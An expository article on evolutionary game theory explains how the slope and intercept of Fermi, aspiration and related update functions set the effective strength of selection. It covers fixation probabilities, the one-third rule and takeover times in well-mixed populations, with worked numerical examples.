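# Fermi and aspiration update functions in evolutionary games: how slope and intercept set the strength of selection

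## How players switch strategies: the game, the population and the update function

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the payoff from each depends on what everyone else is doing. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 to explain why animals often fight with restraint, and economists, physicists and anthropologists have since applied it to people. In the biological version, a successful strategy spreads because its carriers leave more offspring. In the cultural version, players change their strategies instead, so the modeller has to specify when they switch. Most modellers do this with a single curve, the update function, which gives the probability of switching strategy for every possible payoff comparison.

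Modellers choose the shape of this curve, sometimes for convenience, and different modellers have chosen different shapes. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in their review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, describe the rules in use as simplified stand-ins for whatever goes on in the human psyche. As long as payoffs influence switching only slightly, many predictions depend on the curve only through the ratio of its slope to its height, both taken where the payoffs being compared are equal. When payoffs have a stronger influence, the rest of the curve can matter too.

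### A small game in a population of twenty

Suppose two players meet, each holding 2 points. Each can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2 (strategy A), or keep everything (strategy B). Two A-players each end up with 3 points. When an A-player meets a B-player, the A-player ends up with 1 point and the B-player with 4.

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | a = 3 | b = 1 |
| B earns | c = 4 | d = 2 |

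The letters a, b, c and d stand for the same four positions in any game with two players and two strategies. In this one B earns more than A whatever the other player does, and yet two A-players do better than two B-players. That ranking makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard test case for the evolution of cooperation. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, used exactly these four numbers in a population of 20. (For games in groups of n players the notation grows a little: a_k is the payoff to an A-player, and b_k the payoff to a B-player, when k of the other n − 1 group members play A.)

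The simplest population is a well-mixed one, in which every player is equally likely to meet every other. If i of the N players use A, the average payoffs are

π_A = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)] / (N − 1)

π_B = [c·i + d(N − i − 1)] / (N − 1)

The "minus ones" are there because nobody plays against themselves. With ten players of each kind in a population of 20, an A-player averages 37/19, or about 1.95 points, and a B-player 58/19, or about 3.05. The gap is 21/19, or about 1.11 points. In this game the gap is the same for any mix of players, but in most games it changes as one strategy becomes more common, and may change sign.

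### One step of imitation, one step of aspiration

Under pairwise comparison, a random draw picks one player to reconsider and another to serve as the role model. The first player copies the role model's strategy with probability g(β(π_model − π_own)), where g is the update function and β, the selection intensity, scales the payoff difference. With the most common choice, the Fermi function g(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), and β = 1, an A-player who looks at a B-player switches with probability 0.75. A B-player who looks at an A-player switches with probability 0.25, so players sometimes copy the worse strategy. With ten players of each kind, a draw pairs an A-player with a B-player half the time, so the number of A-players falls by one with probability 0.19, rises by one with probability 0.06 and otherwise stays the same.

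An aspiration update involves only one player. A randomly chosen player compares their own payoff with an aspiration level e, the payoff they hope for, and switches to the other strategy with probability g(β(e − π_own)). If e is 2.5 and β is again 1, an A-player, earning 1.95, switches with probability 0.63, and a B-player, earning 3.05, switches with probability 0.37. If e rises to 5, which nobody in this game can earn, these probabilities rise to 0.95 for A-players and 0.88 for B-players. Players still leave A more readily than B, but most of the switching is unrelated to which strategy is better.

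An imitator has to know their own payoff and another player's payoff and strategy. An aspiring player needs only their own payoff and a target, but must already know that another strategy exists, which an imitator learns from the role model. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in structured populations* that copying is a useful shortcut for people unsure of the consequences of their choices, while self-evaluation suits situations where information about others is missing, unreliable or too hard to collect.

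Altrock and Traulsen (2009) note in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* that multiplying all payoffs by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only when the scale of the payoffs is known. Traulsen and colleagues sum a player's payoffs over all 19 encounters, while the formulas above average them, so their β = 0.01 corresponds to β = 0.19 here. Physicists tend to use the reciprocal of β, a noise K = 1/β.

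### Why the two rules need different measures of success

When β is zero, payoffs don't affect switching. Players still switch with probability g(0), so the population changes at random, which is called neutral drift. This drift is the baseline for all other cases, and it is quite different under the Fermi and aspiration rules.

Imitation can only spread strategies that somebody already uses, so once all players share a strategy, imitation can no longer change anything. A finite population will reach this state sooner or later, though Szabó and Fáth point out that the waiting time grows very rapidly with population size. The usual measure of a new strategy's success is its fixation probability, the chance that it spreads from a single player to the whole population. Under neutral drift this probability is 1/N, since each of the N players is equally likely to be the one whose strategy everybody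 eventually holds.

With payoffs switched on, the fixation probability depends on one quantity in each state of the population, the probability of losing an A-player divided by the probability of gaining one. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, give the general formula: multiply these ratios together from state 1 up to state k, add up the products for every k from 1 to N − 1, add 1, and take the reciprocal. In the example game with the Fermi function the ratio is r = exp(21β/19) in every state, so the formula shrinks to

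fixation probability of A = 1 / (1 + r + r² + … + r¹⁹)

A lone cooperator's chance in a population of defectors falls as payoffs matter more, from 5% at β = 0 to 4.5% at β = 0.01, 1.4% at β = 0.1 and about one in two billion at β = 1.

Aspiration updating has no such end point. If all 20 players in the example use A, each earns 3, which is above the aspiration of 2.5, but the next player to reconsider still switches with probability 0.38 at β = 1. Szabó and Fáth call rules that can revive an absent strategy innovative, and they call imitation non-innovative. Because no strategy takes over permanently, it is sensible to measure a strategy's average abundance, which is its long-run average share of the population.

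A population of two players, still with e = 2.5 and β = 1, can have zero, one or two A-players. In the long run it moves up from each state to the next exactly as often as it moves back down, and this balance fixes the share of time spent in each state: 35% with two B-players, 53% with one of each and 13% with two A-players (rounded). The average abundance of A is 39%. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2014) uses the same balance condition to get the exact average abundance for any population size and any β. Under neutral drift with the Fermi function, each player in effect chooses between A and B by an independent coin toss, so the number of A-players follows a binomial distribution and the average abundance is one half. A strategy counts as favoured if its average abundance is above one half.

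Many imitation models include a small probability that an updating player picks a strategy at random, like a mutation in biology. The population then never settles permanently on one strategy, so average abundance is a meaningful measure for imitation too. If these random choices are very rare, each new strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, and fixation probabilities are enough to describe the long-run dynamics. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) uses this simplification for most of its results.

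Most of the exact mathematics concerns weak selection, the limit of small β, where switching is almost random and only the terms proportional to β are kept. For fixation probabilities, Wu and colleagues need N times β to be small, not just β, because a slight bias can add up over many steps. Weak selection is partly a mathematical convenience, but Zhou and colleagues list reasons why it might describe real players: they may be insensitive to payoffs, the strategies may have nearly equal payoffs, or people may be confused about what they earned. Experiments have also measured how people switch.

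### The update function and its common forms

Both rules multiply a payoff comparison by β and feed the result, u, into a function g(u). Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics*, set three conditions on g. Its value lies between 0 and 1, because it is a probability. It increases with u, so a larger shortfall makes switching more likely. Finally, g(0) is above zero, because otherwise nobody would switch at β = 0 and there would be no drift to measure selection against. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, let the curve be flat in places, but for weak selection they need it to be smooth at zero.

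The Fermi function meets all of these conditions. It rises from nearly 0 for large negative u to nearly 1 for large positive u, passing through 0.27 at u = −1, 0.5 at u = 0 and 0.73 at u = 1. Its intercept g(0) is 1/2 and its slope at zero, g'(0), is 1/4, so the line 1/2 + u/4 is tangent to the curve at zero. Under weak selection, u stays small enough for this line to approximate the curve well. The two differ by about 0.0002 at u = 0.2 and by about 0.02 at u = 1. At u = 2, the line has reached 1 while the curve is at 0.88.

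| Update function | g(u) | Intercept g(0) | Slope g'(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (1 + u)/2, for u from −1 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fermi | 1/(1 + exp(−u)) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shifted Fermi | 1/(1 + exp(s − u)) | 1/(1 + exp(s)) | exp(s)/(1 + exp(s))² |
| Error function | (1 + erf(u))/2 | 1/2 | 1/√π ≈ 0.56 |
| Imitate if better | 1 if u > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | none: the curve jumps |
| Proportional imitation | u if u > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | none: the curve has a kink |

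A linear function of u gives values outside the range 0 to 1 when u is large enough, so users of the linear rule limit its range. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) divides the payoff difference by the largest difference that can occur. In the example game that is 4 − 1 = 3 points, and an A-player facing a B-player would then switch with probability 0.68 at the rule's strongest setting. The Fermi function levels off and stays between 0 and 1 for any u, so it needs no such scaling and β can be arbitrarily large.

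The shifted Fermi function describes players who are reluctant to switch strategies. Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, introduced a cost τ of changing strategy, so that copying is more likely than not only when the role model's advantage exceeds τ. In the notation of the table, s = τ/K. Their simulations set both τ and K to 0.1, which gives s = 1. A player who sees someone doing exactly as well then copies with probability 0.27 instead of 0.5, while the slope at zero drops only from 0.25 to 0.20. If τ is a fixed number of points, lowering β also lowers s, so the reluctance fades as selection weakens, but it stays if s itself is fixed, as in the weak-selection analysis by Wu and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues also use a fixed s in their work on mixed populations, where the curve 1/(1 + 10 exp(−u)) has s = ln 10 and an intercept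 of 1/11.

If players always choose the better option but misjudge u by a normally distributed error, the update function is the error-function curve. If the errors follow a logistic distribution instead, it is the Fermi function. The two distributions have similar bell shapes, so the two functions have much the same S-shape once β is adjusted.

The last two rows of the table break the condition on g(0). Under "imitate if better", a player copies anyone who earns more and never anyone who earns the same or less. Proportional imitation does the same, except that the chance of copying grows with the advantage. Under both rules, chance affects when the population changes but not in which direction. A newcomer's fixation probability is therefore either 0 or 1 and, as Wu and colleagues point out, there is no weak-selection limit to study. The lone cooperator in the example never takes over at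 any β above zero. The Fermi function approaches "imitate if better" as β grows, except at exact ties, where the probability of copying is always 1/2.

### Where the rules come from

The formula of the Fermi function is older than its use in imitation. It entered game theory as a way to compare the expected payoffs of a player's own options, rather than the payoffs of two players. In *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, Blume (1993) studied players who interact with only a few others and choose by what he called a log-linear rule. Each option gets a weight, the exponential of β times its expected payoff, and the player picks an option with probability proportional to its weight. With two options, the probability of picking one of them is the Fermi function of the difference between their expected payoffs. In *Population Games*, Blume (1995) traces this model of random choice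 back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, and says the most important reason for using it is that players' rationality has limits that are not modelled.

Blume's players compare the payoffs of their own options, given what the others are currently doing, and use neither other players' payoffs nor an aspiration level. In the mixed population of the example, an A-player faces nine A-players and ten B-players. Keeping A earns 37/19 on average and changing to B would earn 56/19, a gap of exactly 1 point. An imitator would compare its payoff with a B-player's and find a gap of 21/19, because a B-player meets ten A-players, one of whom is the imitator. This third kind of comparison, often called the logit rule, requires knowing the payoff table and the strategies of one's co-players. It can also bring back a strategy that no one is using. *Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled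 by topological frustration* (2017) stresses that the player considers a change even when no neighbour has made it. All three rules use the same curve, so "Fermi updating" in a paper may refer to any of them, though it usually refers to imitation.

Imitation with this curve became common through physics. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, placed cooperators and defectors on a grid, let a random player pick one neighbour, and had the player adopt the neighbour's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(E_Y − E_X)/K)), where E_X and E_Y are the total payoffs of the player and the neighbour. In earlier lattice models, players always copied their most successful neighbour. The noise K allowed for irrational choices, but no one had fitted the rule to behaviour. Szabó and Tőke say they introduced it because it suited their approximation method.

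Traulsen and colleagues applied the rule to well-mixed finite populations in 2006, crediting both predecessors, and named the process pairwise comparison. They took the name Fermi from statistical physics, where the function gives the probability that a particle occupies a state of a given energy. β corresponds to an inverse temperature, so payoffs have little effect on the choice at high temperature and determine it at low temperature. With this function, the ratio of the probability of losing a player to that of gaining one is an exponential of the payoff difference. The products in the fixation formula therefore become sums, and the result holds at every selection intensity. The rule remains standard in recent work, including *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025).

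The idea of aspiration comes from the study of human decisions. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) argued that there was no evidence that people do the calculations of classical rational choice in situations of any complexity. In his example, someone selling a house gets offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller can set an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this procedure satisficing and the acceptable price an "aspiration level", a term he borrowed from psychology. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he credited Kurt Lewin and others with the theories behind the term.

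Evolutionary game theorists kept the boundary but made it gradual, so that a player slightly below the aspiration level is only slightly more likely to switch than one slightly above. They also tend to leave out changes in the aspiration level itself. In Simon's account, aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, and he thought the fall lets a searcher eventually find something satisfactory. Du and colleagues give the whole population one fixed aspiration level in order to study the simplest case. Players who aspire to 5 points in a game that pays at most 4 will therefore never lower their aspiration, and will keep switching.

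## Imitation in well-mixed populations: slope, intercept and the chance of takeover

When players imitate one another, the fixation probability measures how well a new strategy does. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) derive its formula in a few lines in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*.

Let φ_i be the chance that A takes over when i players use it, and let γ_i be the probability of losing an A-player in that state divided by the probability of gaining one. φ_i has to equal the average of the chances after the next step, which leads to

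φ_(i+1) − φ_i = γ_i (φ_i − φ_(i−1))

So each further A-player improves A's chance by γ_i times as much as the one before. A's chance is 0 with no A-players and 1 with N of them, so the improvements add up to 1, and the first of them is φ_1 itself. Hence

φ_1 = 1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(N−1))

This holds for any process that gains or loses one A-player at a time. The update function comes in through γ_i.

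### From the update function to the fixation probability

Under pairwise comparison, the population gains an A-player when a B-player looks at an A-player and copies, and loses one when the roles are the other way round. Both pairings come up equally often, with probability i(N − i)/N² per step, so the pairing probability cancels. What remains is

γ_i = g(−βΔ_i) / g(βΔ_i)

where Δ_i = π_A − π_B is the payoff gap with i A-players. Only the gap counts. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out a consequence for Fermi imitation: if some parameter of a game adds the same amount to both strategies' payoffs, it has no influence on the dynamics at all.

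For small β, a straight line approximates the curve near zero, so g(βΔ) ≈ g(0) + g'(0)βΔ and g(−βΔ) ≈ g(0) − g'(0)βΔ. With R = g'(0)/g(0) for the slope-to-intercept ratio,

γ_i ≈ (1 − RβΔ_i) / (1 + RβΔ_i) ≈ 1 − 2βΔ_i g'(0)/g(0)

The 2 is there because a payoff gap raises one copying probability and lowers the other. To first order, a product of such terms is 1 minus the sum of the corrections, so γ_1γ_2⋯γ_k ≈ 1 − 2Rβ(Δ_1 + … + Δ_k). The gap Δ_i turns up in every product from k = i to k = N − 1, which makes N − i times in all. Therefore

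φ_1 ≈ 1/N + (2Rβ/N²) × [(N − 1)Δ_1 + (N − 2)Δ_2 + … + Δ_(N−1)]

With the payoffs written out, this becomes

φ_1 ≈ 1/N + Rβ × [a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) − c(N + 1) − d(2N − 4)] / (3N)

Wu and colleagues showed in 2010 that, to first order, the curve's slope and height at zero affect the fixation probability only through their ratio R, which always appears multiplied by β. Doubling R and halving β therefore leaves the first-order fixation probability unchanged, so Rβ is the effective strength of selection. This result requires that the curve be smooth at zero, that g(0) and g'(0) both be positive, and that Nβ be small.

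Wu and colleagues plotted their approximations for a population of 100 playing a coordination game with a = 4, b = c = 1 and d = 5. Players do well by matching, and matching on B gives a slightly higher payoff than matching on A. The square bracket is −490, so a lone A-player's chance of taking over changes by about −1.63Rβ. At β = 0.001, the Fermi function, with R = 0.5, lowers this chance from the neutral 0.0100 to 0.0092. The shifted Fermi function 1/(1 + 10 exp(−u)), with R = 10/11, lowers it to 0.0086.

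The reluctant players of the second curve copy rarely, but a larger part of the copying they do depends on payoffs. When A is rare, the payoff gap is nearly 4 points, so u is about 0.004 in size. That moves a Fermi player's copying probability by 0.001 from its starting value of 0.5, and a reluctant player's by only 0.0003 from 0.091. However, γ_i depends on the proportional change, which is 0.2% for the Fermi player and 0.36% for the reluctant player.

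### The ratio for the common curves

| Update function | Ratio g'(0)/g(0) | Selection relative to Fermi, same β | Steps to a neutral takeover, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi, 1/(1 + exp(−u)) | 0.5 | 1 | 19,800 |
| Half the Fermi function | 0.5 | 1 | 39,600 |
| Shifted Fermi, s = 1 | 0.731 | 1.46 | 36,800 |
| Shifted Fermi, 1/(1 + 10 exp(−u)) | 10/11 ≈ 0.909 | 1.82 | 108,900 |
| Linear, (1 + u)/2 | 1 | 2 | 19,800 |
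| Error function, (1 + erf(u))/2 | 1.128 | 2.26 | 19,800 |

For the shifted Fermi function, the ratio is 1/(1 + exp(−s)). It rises from 0.5 at s = 0, where players have no reluctance to copy an equal, towards 1 at large s, where they hardly ever do so. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a larger s as equivalent to a larger β, though the equivalent β is never more than twice the original.

Multiplying a whole curve by a constant scales its slope and intercept equally, so R does not change. The constant also cancels in the exact formula, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of γ_i. If all players become half as likely to copy any given role model, a takeover takes twice as long but is exactly as likely as before, at any β.

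Much of the difference between the curves in the table is a matter of convention. The factor of 2.26 between the error function and the Fermi function mostly reflects how steep each curve is per unit of u. A β from a study with one curve therefore has to be converted by the ratio before it is used with another. For example, players with the curve 1/(1 + 10 exp(−u)) at β = 0.001 have practically the same fixation probabilities as Fermi players at β = 0.0018.

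### The one-third rule

In the sum for φ_1, the payoff gap in the state with one A-player has weight N − 1, and the weights fall steadily to 1 in the state with one B-player left. The weights fall because a drifting population that starts with a single A-player leaves the early states, where A-players are few, more often than the late ones. Payoff differences in the early states therefore have more opportunities to affect the outcome.

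Weights that fall in a straight line have their balance point one third of the way along. In a two-player game the payoff gap is also a straight line as a function of the share of A-players, so its weighted average is simply its value at one third. For a large population,

φ_1 ≈ 1/N + Rβ × Δ(1/3)

A new strategy A is more likely to take over than a neutral one if its players would earn more than the others when a third of the population uses it, which means a + 2b > c + 2d. In a coordination game, A earns more only once its share exceeds x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d), so the condition becomes x* < 1/3. Martin Nowak and colleagues found this one-third rule in 2004 for a model of biological reproduction. Wu and colleagues show that it holds for every pairwise comparison rule whose curve has a positive slope and a positive intercept at zero.

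*Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) reports another interpretation, which Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak proposed in 2007, that during an invasion attempt a player meets B-players on average twice as often as A-players.

In the example, x* is 4/7, far above one third. B needs a share of more than 3/7, also above one third, to earn more than A. A lone B-player among 99 A-players takes over with probability 0.0097 under the Fermi function at β = 0.001. So selection works against a newcomer of either kind. Traulsen and Hauert note that this happens in any coordination game with x* between one third and two thirds.

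For games in groups of n players, the gap is generally a curve, and its value at one third is no longer enough. The same weights then turn the condition into a sum over the possible groups. A newcomer is favoured in a large population if

n(a_0 − b_0) + (n − 1)(a_1 − b_1) + … + (a_(n−1) − b_(n−1)) > 0

For n = 2, this reduces to the one-third rule. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) credits the generalisation to Kurokawa and Ihara (2009) and Gokhale and Traulsen (2010).

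The rule applies to large populations, but the expansion behind it requires Nβ to be small, so β has to shrink faster than N grows. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, analysed the reproduction model when the population becomes large first and selection weak afterwards. A newcomer then has a better-than-neutral chance of takeover only if b ≥ d, which rules out every coordination game, whatever its x*.

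Under the Fermi function, a strategy that weak selection favours can be at a disadvantage when selection is stronger. In a large population playing a game with a = 7, b = c = 0 and d = 3, x* is 0.3, so the one-third rule favours A. A lone A-player's chance of takeover is about 1.4% above the neutral value at Nβ = 0.1, about 1.3% below it at Nβ = 1, and about 4% of it at Nβ = 10. A earns less than B until its share reaches x*, and stronger selection makes it less likely to get that far. The one-third rule also assumes a constant population size. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* gives reasons to expect that no similar rule holds when the size fluctuates.

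### Copying log-odds: why matched curves agree so well

Wu and colleagues carried the expansion to second order in β and found that the second-order term, too, depends on the curve only through R. With the payoff gap written as Δ_i = p·i + q, where p = (a − b − c + d)/(N − 1) and q = (N(b − d) − a + d)/(N − 1), the coefficient of β² is

(2R)² × [p²(N + 1)(N + 2) + 15pq(N + 1) + 30q²] × (N − 1)(N − 2)/(360N)

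In the example, this adds about 0.00003 to the first-order value for the Fermi function and 0.0001 for the reluctant players.

It is surprising that the curvature g''(0) plays no part in a second-order result. The reason becomes visible if one takes logarithms. Define the copying log-odds as

L(u) = ln g(u) − ln g(−u)

which measures how much likelier a copy of the better strategy is than a copy of the worse when the scaled gap is u. Then γ_i = exp(−L(βΔ_i)), so the fixation probability depends on the curve only through L. Swapping u and −u changes the sign of L and nothing else, so L is an odd function, and the power series of an odd function has no square term:

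L(u) = 2Ru + (a constant) × u³ + …

Two curves with the same ratio R therefore have the same L and the same fixation probabilities up to second order in every game. Differences can first appear at u³, where the coefficient involves g''(0) and g'''(0).

We can compare curves at that order by rescaling each one so that L starts with slope 1. In terms of the rescaled variable w, L is exactly w for the Fermi function. To third order, it is w + 0.018w³ for the error function, w + 0.083w³ for the linear curve, and w − 0.004w³ for the curve 1/(1 + 10 exp(−u)). At w = 1 the error function's log-odds are 1.018, less than 2% above the Fermi value. At w = 3 they are 3.47, so copies of the better strategy outnumber copies of the worse by 32 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that the ranking of strategies can also change at still larger β.

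In a two-player game with two strategies, though, the same strategy has the better chance of takeover under any increasing curve, at any β. The chance that a lone B-player takes over, divided by the chance that a lone A-player does, is the product of all the γ_i, so its logarithm is minus the sum of all the L(βΔ_i). If we pair the state with i A-players with the state with N − i, the two gaps add up to the same total for every i. The sum of the two log-odds has the same sign as that total, because L is odd and increasing. For large N, A has the better chance if x* is below one half, and B otherwise. In the example, B's chance is higher by about 5% with the Fermi function and 9% with the reluctant players.

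Working with L also shows which changes to a curve leave fixation probabilities unchanged. In *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014) multiply the Fermi function by a factor h(u) that is the same for u and −u. The factor cancels in γ_i, so every fixation probability is unchanged at every β. One of their factors is h(u) = 2/3 − 1/(3 cosh u). A player with this curve copies an equal with probability 1/6 and a far more successful player with probability close to 2/3. The curve looks quite unlike the Fermi function, but measuring takeover probabilities could not distinguish the two.

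Imitation can be compared with the Moran process, a standard model of biological reproduction in which an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Fitness is some increasing function f of β times payoff. To first order, the fixation probabilities of the two kinds of process agree if f'(0)/f(0) = 2g'(0)/g(0). Exact agreement for all games and all β requires that fitness be an exponential function of payoff and that L be a straight line. If g(u) and g(−u) must also add up to 1, only the Fermi function meets these conditions. The popular choice f = 1 + βπ therefore has no exact counterpart among rules that compare payoff differences. Different fitness functions in the Moran process also stop agreeing at a lower order than different imitation functions do. Wu and colleagues found in 2010 that the Moran process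 already depends at second order on f''(0) and on the payoffs themselves, not only on their differences.

### How long a takeover lasts

The log-odds determine which way the population moves when it moves, and they leave open how long it waits in between. The average wait in a state with i A-players is

N² / (i(N − i)) ÷ [g(βΔ_i) + g(−βΔ_i)] steps

In a population of 100 with one A-player and no selection (β = 0), the number of A-players first changes after 101 steps on average for the Fermi function and 556 for the curve 1/(1 + 10 exp(−u)), which makes players more reluctant to imitate. A successful takeover by one player lasts N(N − 1)/g(0) steps on average, where g(0) is the probability of imitation at equal payoffs. That is 19,800 steps for the Fermi function and 108,900 for the other curve, or 198 and 1,089 generations of N steps. Takeovers are rare and most newcomers vanish quickly,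 so the average time until the population is uniform again, whichever strategy wins, is much shorter. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, by Altrock and Traulsen, gives this average, which is about 1,035 steps for the Fermi function and N = 100.

With selection, the slopes cancel in the sum g(βΔ) + g(−βΔ), so to first order the waits do not change. What changes is how often the population visits each state, and that depends on Rβ. Since each visit costs a time proportional to 1/g(0), the first-order term of the takeover time scales with R/g(0), which is g'(0)/g(0)². Wu and colleagues give it as

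−β × [g'(0)/g(0)²] × p × N(N − 1)(N² + N − 6)/18

The factor g'(0)/g(0)² is 1 for the Fermi function and 10 for the reluctant players, although R differs by a factor of only 1.82. In the example at β = 0.001, selection shortens a successful takeover by about 390 steps for the Fermi function and 3,900 for the reluctant players. These reductions are 2.0% and 3.6% of the respective neutral times, again a factor of 1.82 apart. The reductions in steps differ by more because takeover takes longer for reluctant players even without selection.

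Only p appears in this term, so a constant advantage doesn't speed up successful takeovers to first order. This follows from a symmetry. In any process of this kind, a lone A-player that takes over needs as long on average as a lone B-player that does. Swapping the names of the strategies must therefore leave the time unchanged, and the swap changes q but not p. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 2, p is zero, so weak selection has no first-order effect on how long a successful cooperator needs to take over, even though it makes success less likely. By contrast, Altrock and Traulsen found that the first-order term of the average time until either strategy has won depends only on q, which for large N is close to b − d, the newcomer's advantage while it is rare.

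A strategy can be better in every state and still take longer to take over than a neutral one. Suppose A always earns 2, while B earns 1 against A and 0 against B. A's advantage is about 2 points when A is rare and about 1 point when it is common. Since the constant part of this advantage has no first-order effect on takeover time, the game acts like one where the advantage runs from +1/2 to −1/2, which favours whichever strategy is rare and keeps the population mixed. With the Fermi function, N = 100 and β = 0.001, a successful takeover takes about 50 steps longer than the neutral average of 19,800. The effect is tiny, and Altrock and Traulsen show that it reverses under strong selection. Individual takeover times vary widely around the average.

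The curvature g''(0) enters at second order, because g(βΔ) + g(−βΔ) ≈ 2g(0) + g''(0)β²Δ². Two curves with the same R and g(0) can differ in g''(0), and then no change of β makes their takeover times agree. Wu and colleagues conclude that weak selection is universal for takeover times only to first order. The discrepancy is small in a large population, because the curvature changes the neutral time by a fraction of order β², whereas the other second-order terms are of order N²β². In the example, the curvature of 1/(1 + 10 exp(−u)) shortens a takeover of about 105,000 steps by about a fifth of a step.

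### Curves and rules for which the ratio fails

Since everything so far rests on the slope at zero, a curve that is flat there escapes it. Wu and colleagues construct one, g(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u³)). It rises from 0 to 1 like the Fermi function, but players with this curve hardly react to small differences. Its ratio is 0, and the first- and second-order terms of the fixation probability vanish with it. The first effect of payoffs is proportional to β³ and to the weighted sum of the cubes of the gaps. Cubing gives large gaps more influence, so the balance point moves. For large N the formula of Wu and colleagues puts the threshold at the solution of

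1 − 5x* + 10x*² − 10x*³ = 0

which is about 0.377. In a coordination game with x* = 0.35, selection would favour a newcomer under this curve and oppose it under the Fermi function. *Fixation in large populations* reaches the same conclusion from the other side: the one-third rule follows when the leading term of the log-difference in fitness, which corresponds to L here, is linear in the share of A-players.

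The effect of a kink at zero depends on the intercept. Proportional imitation has an intercept of zero, so the ratio of slope to intercept is undefined, but rules of this kind are still used. *When Less is More* (2025) models deception between senders and receivers, with players imitating only more successful peers. Chance still affects the direction of change, because players compare payoffs from a single round, in which a strategy that is worse on average can earn more. This randomness comes from the game, so the slope and intercept of the update function don't describe it.

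A kink matters less when the intercept is positive. For example, players might copy anyone doing no better than themselves with probability 0.2, and anyone doing better with probability 0.2 + u. The curve then has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right. Because L compares g on the two sides of zero, it starts as a straight line whose slope is the sum of the two one-sided slopes, divided by g(0). The first-order result therefore holds with the average of the two slopes in place of g'(0), here giving 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the one-third rule holds too. The agreement at second order is lost, since L now contains a term in u² whose sign changes at zero. General theories of weak selection usually exclude such cases by assumption. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (McAvoy and Allen, 2019), for instance, assumes that the probabilities of all changes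 vary smoothly with selection intensity near zero.

In *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*, Huang, Chen and Wang (2018) object to the more basic assumption that β and the payoff gap enter the update function as a product. They let the copying probability be any function g(β, Δ) whose derivative with respect to β at β = 0 has the form k_0Δ + c_0. The fixation probability then contains k_0 in place of the slope g'(0), and the sign of k_0 determines the direction of selection. If k_0 is negative, the one-third rule reverses and selection favours newcomers with x* above one third. If k_0 is zero, higher-order terms determine the direction.

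Szabó and Hauert's cost of changing strategy is an example. If the cost is a fixed number of points τ, the copying probability is 1/(1 + exp(β(τ − Δ))), which is not a function of βΔ alone. Its derivative with respect to β at β = 0 is (Δ − τ)/4, so k_0 = 1/4 and c_0 = −τ/4. The constant c_0 is the same whether the model is better or worse off than the player, so it cancels in γ_i. A cost fixed in points therefore slows copying but leaves the first-order fixation probability the same as under the plain Fermi function. The ratio 1/(1 + exp(−s)) applies when s stays fixed as β goes to zero.

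A negative k_0 is harder to motivate. When β and Δ enter as a product, k_0 is g'(0), which cannot be negative for an increasing curve. A negative value means that players under weak selection prefer to copy those who earn less. Huang and colleagues' remark that k_0 may depend on the payoffs is more relevant to existing models. For example, k_0 depends on the payoffs when a rule divides each payoff difference by the largest one possible in the game, so that multiplying all payoffs by ten changes nothing.

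Huang and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations of 100 players in a game where A always earns more than B. They use one constant, 2k_0/g(0), for both the chance of takeover and its duration. Curves with a larger constant than the Fermi function's made A more likely to take over and shortened the takeover, including at intermediate β. One constant is enough because they fix the neutral copying probability at 1/2, where 2g'(0)/g(0) and g'(0)/g(0)² are equal. For the reluctant players in the example, the first is 1.82 and the second is 10.

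## Aspiration in well-mixed populations: slope, intercept and how common a strategy becomes

Among aspiring players, the measure of a strategy's success is its average abundance. For small β, the update function affects both this abundance and the fixation probability through the slope-to-intercept ratio R multiplied by β. The two measures depend on payoffs in different mixtures of strategies, so aspiration and imitation can favour opposite strategies in games played in groups.

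### A population that hovers around one half

In the model of Du and colleagues, a player's payoff is the average over all the groups of n that could form around them. If i of the N players use A, one update changes the number of A-players by at most one:

probability of gaining an A-player = (N − i)/N × g(β(e − π_B))

probability of losing an A-player = i/N × g(β(e − π_A))

When β is zero, both values of g equal g(0), so the more B-players there are, the more likely the next switch is to produce an A-player. The same thing happens in the Ehrenfest urn, a physics model in which randomly chosen balls move between two containers and end up spread about evenly. Imitation lacks this tendency towards equal numbers of A- and B-players.

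The intercept g(0) sets how fast a population that updates by aspiration returns to an even split between the two strategies. On average, a deviation from that split shrinks to about 37% of its size in N/(2g(0)) steps. For N = 100, this takes 100 steps with the Fermi function and 550 with the reluctant players' curve, 1/(1 + 10 exp(−u)). A neutral takeover by imitation takes 19,800 steps in a population of the same size. Once the starting point no longer matters, a population of 100 has between 40 and 60 A-players about 96% of the time.

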